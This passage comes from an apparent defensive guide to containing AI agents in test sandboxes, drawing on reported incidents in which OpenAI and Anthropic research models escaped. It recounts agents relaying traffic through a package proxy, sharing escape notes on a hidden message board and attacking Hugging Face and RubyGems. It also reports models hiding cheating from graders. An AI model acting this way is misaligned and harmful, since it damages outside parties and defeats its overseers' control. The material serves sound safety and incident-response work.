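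Giving the agent an acceptable way to give up helps here too, as it does when a package is missing. In another incident from Anthropic's review, the test environment shut down a research model's intended target, and the model went on to attack strangers' machines. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a configuration error kept the command from working.

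### What registries can do

PyPI's checks delayed Mythos 5 for most of its run. PyPI had blocked many providers of disposable email addresses, but Mythos 5 got past the checks with one that PyPI had missed. A registry could instead hold every new account's first packages until a scanner has examined them. In this case, PyPI might have found the malware before anyone outside could install the package. Holding packages would also delay honest newcomers.

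Limiting packages per account helps only if accounts are hard to get. At RubyGems, the agents submitted about 1,000 packages a day. With a limit of five a day for new accounts, they would have needed 200 accounts to submit that many. That would stop most people, but Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had bypassed the registry's email confirmation and created accounts in large numbers. RubyGems would also have had to limit how many accounts could come from one network and how many new packages it accepted from all new accounts together. A total limit slows honest newcomers during an attack but doesn't shut them out for four days.

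Stronger identity checks, such as a verified phone number or a payment card, would make mass registration expensive, but they would also exclude some volunteers, including people with good reasons to publish under a pseudonym. A registry can reserve the strictest checks for accounts that publish unusually fast or claim names resembling those of popular packages. These checks don't help when an attacker takes over an established account, as happened with axios, because the real owner has already passed them. For those accounts, requiring the owner to approve each release on a separate device is more useful, because an agent with a stolen key can't give that approval.

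## Testing the limits before the agent runs

A firewall rule or a read-only login limits an agent only if it works as intended. To check that, the operator has to try the forbidden actions from inside the sandbox before any agent starts work there.

### Why an assurance or a prompt is not evidence

A partner may be mistaken in saying that a test environment is offline. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, both companies wrongly believed this, and neither discovered the open connection until July, although the earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed dated from April. One attempt to open an outside web page from inside the environment would have revealed the connection.

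A statement in the prompt that there is no internet access is even weaker evidence, because it affects only the model and not the network. A false statement can do harm by leading the model to treat a stranger's server as part of the exercise. The operator should include the statement only after confirming it with a test, and should run that test in a partner's environment too.

### An acceptance test for the example laboratory

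An acceptance test is a fixed set of checks that an environment must pass before anyone uses it. A program can run most of these checks without a language model. The program should run in a sandbox started exactly as an agent's would be, with the same image, account, login and network.

| Check | What the program tries | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked destinations | Connecting to an outside server that the laboratory owns, to internal machines, to the cloud metadata service and to another sandbox | Every connection fails, and the outside server records no visit |
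| Permitted services | Changing a setting, creating a user, renewing a token and uploading a file, both with the agent's login and without one | The gateway refuses every request |
| Dummy secrets | Finding fake passwords that staff have planted outside the agent's permitted area | The program finds none |
| Separate runs | Leaving a harmless marker in each permitted service and looking for it from a second sandbox | The second sandbox finds no marker |
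| Normal work | Installing an approved package and reading a permitted page | Both succeed |

The last check is needed because a sandbox with a broken network would pass the first one. For the same reason, staff should occasionally deliberately unblock a forbidden destination and confirm that the program reports it.

The laboratory should own the outside server so that it can read the server's log, because a program may receive an error even though its message got out. The attempts should use domain names as well as IP addresses, and traffic other than web requests. They should also start from every machine the agent may take over as part of its task. In Anthropic's tests, the open connection was on the machines the model used during the exercise.

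Test requests that try to change a permitted service should go to a copy of it, in case one succeeds. The gateway should refuse these requests before they reach the service. If the package proxy instead refuses one because the login lacks permission, the request has already reached the proxy's code, where an unknown flaw might let a similar request through.

Staff should plant a different dummy secret in each place that would hold a real one, such as the harness's settings, the host's files, the proxy's configuration and the broker. If a dummy turns up in the sandbox, staff can tell which place it leaked from, and they don't have to change any real passwords afterwards.

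All these checks try known routes, so they can't rule out a zero-day. The three requests that failed on OpenAI's rebuilt proxy on 6 July showed that it refused those requests, but it could still have had an internet connection.

The operator should therefore repeat the test connections used for the reach list from the machine behind each permitted service. On OpenAI's rebuilt proxy, this would probably have revealed the open connection on the first day. This is the most useful check against zero-days because the operator can run it without knowing the flaw.

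After the scripted checks, a skilled attacker should try to escape the agent's environment. In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It recommends that both people and AI systems attack the controls before an operator relies on them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The guidance advises using AI systems only where their out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. A laboratory can meet that condition by testing a copy of the environment on a network with no physical connection to anything else.

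### When to test again

Any change to the environment can open a gap, so the limits should be retested after every change, including a new sandbox image, a kernel patch, another allowlist entry, a new credential, or an update to the harness or a permitted service. The harness can enforce this by storing a hash of the whole configuration with each test result and blocking any run whose configuration no longer matches the hash.

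A hash does not cover a service that another team changes without telling anyone, so the quick checks should run each time an agent starts, and the full set every night. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly, and eventually continuously.

An environment that contained an early version of a model may not contain a later one, even if nothing else has changed. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model, it found that the model had probed forbidden infrastructure more often as training went on. Some of those attempts had helped it complete tasks, so training had rewarded them.

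National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the October guidance asks operators to confirm that the allowlist, permissions, logs, monitors and shutdown controls work before agents resume after an incident. It also suggests replaying the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. A replay is worth doing, but it tests only the route used in that incident. OpenAI's agents used a different flaw for their second escape, so a replay on 6 July could have passed and falsely reassured operators.

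### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the laboratory gives a capable agent 300 trial runs and none escapes. If p is the chance of an escape in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

An escape rate of 1% would produce about 12 escapes in 1,200 runs. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to distinguish a perfect sandbox from one that fails once in several hundred runs. When a large number of trials produces no escapes, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the 95% upper confidence bound on the escape rate.

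| Clean trial runs | 95% upper bound on the escape rate | Expected escapes in 1,200 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 114 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 12 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 70,000 | 0.004% | 0.05 |

At the rate in the last row, the chance of at least one escape in 1,200 runs is about 5%. Few operators could run 70,000 full-length trials after each change. A practical number of trials is a good way to find a bad sandbox, but it can't show that a sandbox is safe enough when a single escape could do serious damage.

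The calculation also assumes that the laboratory detects every escape. If it detects only half of them, the upper bound after 300 runs with no detected escapes doubles to about 2%, or 24 escapes in 1,200 runs. Staff should judge each run by firewall and server logs that the agent can't change, not by the agent's own account.

Companies sometimes cite a clean record without the figures needed to interpret it. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* states that none of the security company's offensive agents has escaped its sandbox, and credits seven independent layers of control. That is encouraging, but readers cannot put an upper limit on the escape rate without knowing how many runs there were, how long they lasted, and how capable the models were.

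Trials should last as long as the real runs, because even 300 ten-minute trials reveal little about what an agent will do in its tenth hour. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board.

### Why shared information breaks the calculation

Runs are independent only if what happens in one does not affect the others. OpenAI's agents broke this condition by leaving each other messages on a message board. Their first successful use of the proxy to reach the internet, on 26 May, relied partly on information from the board. After one agent has found a way out and described it, the next agent only has to follow the description.

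Suppose the 300 clean trials consisted of ten batches of 30, and the agents in each batch shared a proxy where they could leave notes. In the extreme case, either all 30 agents in a batch escape or none do. The laboratory then has ten independent observations instead of 300, and the upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

In 1,200 runs, a 26% escape rate would mean about 310 escapes, occurring in groups of 30. Real agents would fall somewhere between this case and full independence, but the operator doesn't know where.

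Even separate batches can affect one another if files remain in a shared service. Early trials may show no problem because previous runs haven't yet left anything useful there. The laboratory should give every run its own storage, delete it afterwards, and use the marker check above to confirm that runs can't exchange messages. If runs have to share a service, the trials should include large groups running together for as long as they would in practice.

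### Tasks that nobody has solved

The choice of trial tasks matters as much as their number. ExploitGym, the cybersecurity benchmark that OpenAI's agents were working on in July, has 898 tasks. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of them (22%) despite many attempts. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one:

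(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. The benchmark's creators had said that a fraction might be impossible, but OpenAI's count shows only that no model has solved them so far. OpenAI considers the difficult tasks a significant reason its models probed their sandboxes. But agents also spend longer on hard tasks, and longer runs by themselves led to more probing, so the figure of 47 does not measure the effect of difficulty alone.

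Trials that use only solvable tasks can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose 300 clean trials on solvable tasks give an upper bound of 1% on the escape rate. If escapes follow the same pattern as messages, which nobody has established, the bound for a mixture with 22% unsolved tasks would be about 11%, or some 130 escapes in 1,200 runs. The operator should therefore include tasks that have no permitted solution and see whether the agent reports the problem or starts looking for a way to escape.

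In ordinary work, the operator should try to avoid giving agents impossible tasks. Before a run, someone can check that every file and service the task requires is available inside the sandbox. For a benchmark, a person or program can also confirm that a reference solution works with the tools provided. OpenAI points out that impossible tasks are hard to avoid in large-scale training, where unreliable infrastructure can make a solvable task impossible partway through. The sandbox therefore has to contain the agent even when it gets an impossible task by accident.

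### What production instructions change

The hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure, mentioned earlier, comes from preliminary experiments on ExploitGym in which OpenAI compared its production harness and instructions with the short, generic instructions it uses to test research models. OpenAI's report attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the Codex harness in another.

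OpenAI writes only that attacks "can" fall a hundredfold, so that figure may be the best result rather than the average. The harness and the production instructions also changed together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The instructions do, however, take almost no effort to add.

Isolation would still be necessary even if better instructions reliably reduced attacks a hundredfold. If half of all runs attacked infrastructure with the short instructions, 0.5% would still do so with the better ones, or about six runs in 1,200. If agents can share information, one of those six could be enough. Better instructions don't reduce the model's ability to attack, and they don't stop a malicious package from running its own code.

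Laboratories often measure a model's full cyber ability with its usual restrictions removed, so production instructions are least available where the danger is greatest. Anthropic describes containment as controlling what an agent can do rather than supervising what it does. An operator should test the sandbox without the production instructions, then add them for the real runs where possible.

### What the published yardsticks measure

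OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, released *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025 (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Its ten risks include tool misuse, excessive privileges, compromised supply chains, unexpected code execution and rogue agents. Operators can use the list to check whether they have overlooked a major risk, but it does not measure how well a control works.

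The list also needs careful reading, because an example may not cover the whole risk. The launch article's example of insecure communication between agents is forged messages that mislead other agents. The messages on OpenAI's board were genuine, but the agents should not have been able to exchange them at all. An operator who only verified each message's sender would have left the board in place.

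In May 2026, CISA (2026), the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on adopting agents. According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, the guidance tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods mature, and to prioritise containment and the ability to undo damage over efficiency. This is a sound principle for planning, but operators can't test a sandbox against it.

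The October guidance is closer to an acceptance test. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. Its ten voluntary practices range from technical controls to public reporting, and it advises operators to expect agents to find misconfigurations and flaws frequently. An organisation can use the practices to check whether it has taken the right steps, but not to estimate how likely its sandbox is to contain an agent. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

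The guidance focuses on actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. It counts actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so they fall outside its definition of a control incident. An operator who tested only for control incidents would miss attacks that arrive through packages and tool servers.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, criticises this exclusion and the omission of logins and access tokens from the guidance's list of things to monitor. The second criticism is fair about monitoring, but the guidance does tell operators to limit each agent's access to what its task requires. NIST also plans to update its general incident-response guidance for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and the update may bring more detailed advice.

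Of these yardsticks, only *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (georgebuilds, March 2026) scores individual sandboxes. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: code isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. It scores each layer from 0 to 4 for strength and from 0 to 3 for how finely the operator can adjust it. The strength scale works as follows.

| Strength | Meaning | Example |
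|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Open network |
| 1 | The agent's code can ignore or undo the limit | Proxy address in an environment variable |
| 2 | Separate software enforces it, and the operator can change it | Ordinary container |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can weaken it during the session | Blocked system calls |
| 4 | The thing to protect is not in the sandbox | No network device |

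The scale usefully distinguishes limits that a program can ignore from limits that it can't. It also shows where protection is uneven. For example, the cloud sandbox E2B gets 4 for isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read the passwords. georgebuilds warns that a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable passwords gives a false sense of security.

The scores are less informative about zero-days because they reflect how firmly a limit applies, not how much code behind it could contain an unknown flaw. SharedContext's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a copy of the scoring guide, gives a 3 to both process-level restrictions and a user-space kernel such as gVisor, even though process-level restrictions usually leave much more of the host's kernel open to attack.

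The network score can also miss indirect access. According to TechRadar, the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed if files, network and credentials each score at least 2. Using early public statements, the article gave OpenAI's July environment about 2 for network and 0 or 1 for credentials, so the environment would have failed this test. Removing the shared login on 6 July might have raised the credentials score enough for the environment to pass, but the agents escaped again two days later.

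Most of the 26 published product scores are based on documentation rather than hands-on tests, which makes them preliminary under the scoring guide. Scores can also depend on settings that a user has not turned on. Claude Code gets 3 for both isolation and network, although its sandbox is off by default. Blocked commands may also run again outside the sandbox unless the operator forbids it, and the guide allows no more than 1 for a layer with such an exception.

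georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the highest score at each layer. This helps to find gaps, but under that rule an extra product can never lower the total, even though every added service may contain a flaw and have its own network connection. After combining two products, the operator should draw up the reach list again and run the acceptance test on the combination. The project includes a program for checking scores against a running sandbox, which could be part of that test.

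## Monitoring runs and stopping them

An environment can pass every test and still contain a flaw that an agent finds on its first day. The operator then has to notice what the agent is doing and stop it quickly.

### Which package traffic deserves an alert

GitLab describes traffic through a proxy that serves build machines as monotonous, with short connections, small downloads and mostly successful requests. Agents that only install packages should produce similar traffic, so unusual activity is easy to define. GitLab suggests alerts for long connections, bulk outbound transfers, runs of requests for missing packages and any call to an administrative route. After the July incident, there is good reason to also alert on uploads and on connections from the proxy to unfamiliar hosts.

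| Signal | Possible innocent cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Upload or other write request | None, if agents only install packages | Pause all runs that share the proxy |
| Call to an administrative or token route | None | Pause all runs that share the proxy |
| Proxy contacts a host that is not a permitted registry | A registry has moved its files | Block the connection and pause all runs |
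| Large transfer out of the sandbox or proxy | A misconfigured backup | Pause the run and check |
| Many requests for missing packages | The model is guessing names | Pause the run and check |
| Connection that stays open | A very large package or a slow registry | Check |

The operator should alert on refused requests as well as successful ones. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, three requests for outside addresses failed on 6 July at 12:56 UTC. OpenAI doesn't say who made them. If agents did, an alert would have given staff 35 hours' warning before an agent got through.

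Monitoring programs that learn what is normal from past traffic need clean runs to learn from. The earliest agent upload to Artifactory that OpenAI has confirmed dates from 20 April, 36 days before agents first relayed a request through it. A program that learned from the traffic in June would have treated uploads as normal, whereas a fixed rule against uploads would have raised an alert in April. The uploaded file may have been harmless, but the alert would have led someone to a shared login that allowed more than downloads.

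No single monitoring signal is enough. On 12 July, agents used Artifactory to fetch a private 731 MB file from outside. An alert for large outbound transfers would have missed it because the data was inbound, but an alert for unfamiliar hosts would probably have caught it.

Suppose the example laboratory starts 1,000 runs a day and one run in 10,000 attacks the proxy. An alert for missing packages catches 90% of attacks but also goes off in 1% of harmless runs. If a is the share of runs that attack, d the share of attacks detected and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

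a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f) ≈ 0.9%.

With these invented figures, staff would get about ten false alarms a day and one real alarm every 11 days. An alert for uploads might go off in only 0.01% of harmless runs, and then nearly half of its alerts would be real. This difference is why the table treats the two signals differently.

### Logs the agent can't change

The gateway, firewalls, proxy and harness should each record the time, the run, the destination, the amount of data in each direction and whether the request succeeded. They should send each entry immediately to a separate machine that the sandboxes and permitted services can't administer. Their login to that machine should let them add entries but not change or delete them.

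The log machine needs its own administrators and password store. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to turn off the monitoring or read what the defenders know. If a machine stops sending log entries, the operator should treat this as an alert and start no new runs on that machine.

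OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to hide cheating from automatic graders by altering their own output records, but it saw no attempt that changed the logs its graders and monitors read.

Operators also need to keep logs long enough to check claims made months after an attack. Researchers traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI four months after it happened, and an operator who deletes logs after 30 days could not check such a claim. A year is a reasonable minimum for records of outbound connections, which take up little space.

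### Monitoring the model's reasoning

A second model can read an agent's written reasoning and its actions and alert staff to signs of trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors were not running on the July tests. OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it used hindsight from the same incident to improve the monitors for this review. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This monitoring is worth having, but it helps only if someone stops the run after an alert.

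### The 55 days before containment

Agents first relayed a request through Artifactory on 26 May. OpenAI contained them on 20 July, 55 days later and 23 days after an alert on 27 June.

| Period in 2026 | Days | What staff knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 27 June | 32 | An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Training and tests continued |
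| 27 June to 5 July | 8 | Responders had traced a port sweep to agents using the proxy as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 to 7 July | 2 | Agents had gained administrator access to the proxy | OpenAI rebuilt the proxy and resumed the tests |
| 7 to 19 July | 12 | OpenAI reports no new alert | The tests continued |
| 19 to 20 July | 1 | An alert had revealed unusual use of the proxy's accounts | OpenAI stopped the tests and cut network access |

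The agents lost internet access through the proxy late on 4 July and next reached the internet just over three days later, on 8 July.

The longest delay followed the late-May sighting. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew then that its models were using a software flaw to reach the internet. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board. The responders who had found it on 27 June apparently had not told them. When the company rebuilt the proxy, it had discovered the board twice but did not understand what it meant.

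OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June. The alert may have looked like the test working as intended, because probing machines is normal in a hacking test. But the agents were using the laboratory's own proxy, which was not their target. Before a cybersecurity test, the operator should list the machines agents may attack, so responders can treat an attack on anything else as a reason to stop.

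The June decision added eight days, but the decision to resume on 7 July probably did more harm, because the entire break-in at Hugging Face took place in the next 12 days. If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June and then made the same repairs, the agents might still have returned through a different flaw. Keeping the tests off until the proxy no longer had an open internet connection would have removed the route they used.

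Few people may have been watching during those 12 days. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* reports that four people told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without default monitoring, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. OpenAI confirms only the narrower point about its reasoning monitors.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, broke out of the proxy's container at 15:59 and created another administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning.

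All three alerts came on weekends: Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July (the day after Independence Day), and Sunday 19 July at 12:03 UTC, just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI does not blame staffing, but agents work at the same speed all week. Attackers also moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

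Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly reviewed most of this record. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore doesn't cover the May sighting, the June advice or the response on 19 July. OpenAI's technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day goes slightly further and says they "should have".

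### Who may stop a run

OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Responders who receive the most severe alerts can end the experiment themselves. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If the alert of 27 June had counted as severe, the rule would have required the responders to pause the run, because they had confirmed that the alert was real. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. This assumes somebody saw the alert immediately and could stop every run involved.

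OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity, but it could take an hour to pause a test. An agent that already has a working method may need only half an hour to take over a proxy. OpenAI is building a system that ends tests automatically if the people it alerts don't respond, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

For clear signals, the example laboratory should pause first and investigate afterwards. Suppose that pausing one run costs $50, pausing every run that shares the proxy costs $20,000, and an uncontained attack costs $1 million. Only 0.9% of the missing-package alerts are real, so ignoring one has an expected cost of about $9,000. That justifies pausing the single run but not every run that shares the proxy. An upload alert has a nearly even chance of being real, so ignoring it has an expected cost of about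 $470,000, which clearly justifies pausing them all. These costs are invented too, and a laboratory should replace them with its own.

Any on-call responder should be able to stop a run without asking the team that owns it, because that team has a deadline and a reason to hope the alert is false. Restarting the run should require approval from someone outside the team who has seen every earlier report about the environment and a passed acceptance test. On 7 July, an outside reviewer might have asked about the late-May sighting.

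The stop mechanism has to work from outside the sandbox, because asking the agent to stop is not enough. Ending one run is also not enough if other runs can read its messages, so the harness should be able to halt runs by model, by task and by the services they share. OpenAI is developing similar controls.

A running copy of a model is easy to overlook. OpenAI reported all workloads involving the research model's family shut down by 23 July, stopped the remaining training and use of the model on 25 July, and found one more version from the family on 29 July, nine days after containment. A current list of every model version and where it is running would shorten such a search.

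### The order of response

The operator should cut access first, because the agents keep working while people investigate. Staff block the sandboxes and the shared services at the network's outer firewall and freeze the sandboxes without deleting them.

Next, staff preserve evidence by copying the memory and disks of the affected machines, the proxy's storage and anything the agents left on outside services. OpenAI's rebuild on 6 July wiped the message board from the live proxy, but responders had kept the old storage. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside account the agents had used. OpenAI warned Hugging Face and learned that it had already revoked two of the credentials. The companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. If responders had deleted the files, OpenAI might have discovered its part in the attack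 much later.

Staff then revoke every credential the agents could have read, including the keys that sign new logins. If copying the evidence would take hours, they should revoke the credentials first. The operator can't revoke credentials that belong to other people, so it has to tell their owners.

The next step is to use clean images to rebuild every machine the agents may have controlled. OpenAI rebuilt only the proxy in early July, but after 19 July it began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. The acceptance test should pass before any agent returns.

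The operator should report a flaw to the software's maker as soon as it can describe the problem, because other customers are exposed too. OpenAI reported the token flaw to JFrog on 6 July, the day after responders found the break-in. OpenAI's account of that report doesn't mention the flaw that agents had been using to relay requests since 26 May. If OpenAI had investigated the late-May sighting promptly, JFrog could have started on a fix about six weeks earlier.

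The operator usually notifies affected parties last because it first has to learn who they are. If agents may still be inside somebody else's system, the operator should warn that system's owner immediately, even with incomplete information.

Analysis tools have to be ready before an incident. Hugging Face wanted AI models to help examine more than 17,000 recorded actions by its attackers, but commercial models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

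### Disclosure to Hugging Face and RubyGems

OpenAI handled the two attacks on outside services very differently.

| | Hugging Face | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|
| Main attack | 11 to 13 July | 11 and 12 May |
| First public report of an attack | Hugging Face, 16 July | RubyGems, 12 May |
| First public identification of OpenAI's agents | OpenAI, 21 July | Kitts and colleagues, 11 September |
| Time from the start of the main attack to that identification | 10 days | 123 days |
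| OpenAI's public account | Technical report and outside review | Short statement to the press |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found evidence of a connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day, and told the public the next day. That was prompt, although Hugging Face might soon have identified OpenAI without help, since it had already published its own account and had OpenAI's proxy address in its records.

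RubyGems apparently heard nothing from OpenAI for four months. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the researchers understood, from conversations with people in the RubyGems community, that OpenAI never told the registry it was responsible. OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement only after Kitts and colleagues published their findings. It said the agents had used RubyGems to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information".

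That statement leaves out the attempt to steal users' API keys. According to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, the RubyGems team confirmed that the method could have worked under narrow conditions. The agents tried it on 12 May, and RubyGems published its advisory about the flaw on 22 July, so a warning from OpenAI in May could have shortened the exposure by up to 71 days.

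Willison sees two explanations, both bad. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face incident, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. A third possibility is that OpenAI had found some of the activity and was still reviewing it, since its statement mentions a broader review, but even then RubyGems would have needed to know.

Operators can't rely on the law to settle when they must disclose a breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach. An operator can set its own deadline, for example 24 hours from the first credible evidence that its agents entered or attacked somebody else's system. The notice should give the times, the addresses and accounts the agents used, any credentials they saw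 and the flaw they exploited.

Operators should also check their logs whenever a service their agents might use reports an unexplained attack. If OpenAI had searched its outbound logs for RubyGems' address when the registry announced the attack, it might have identified the source that week.
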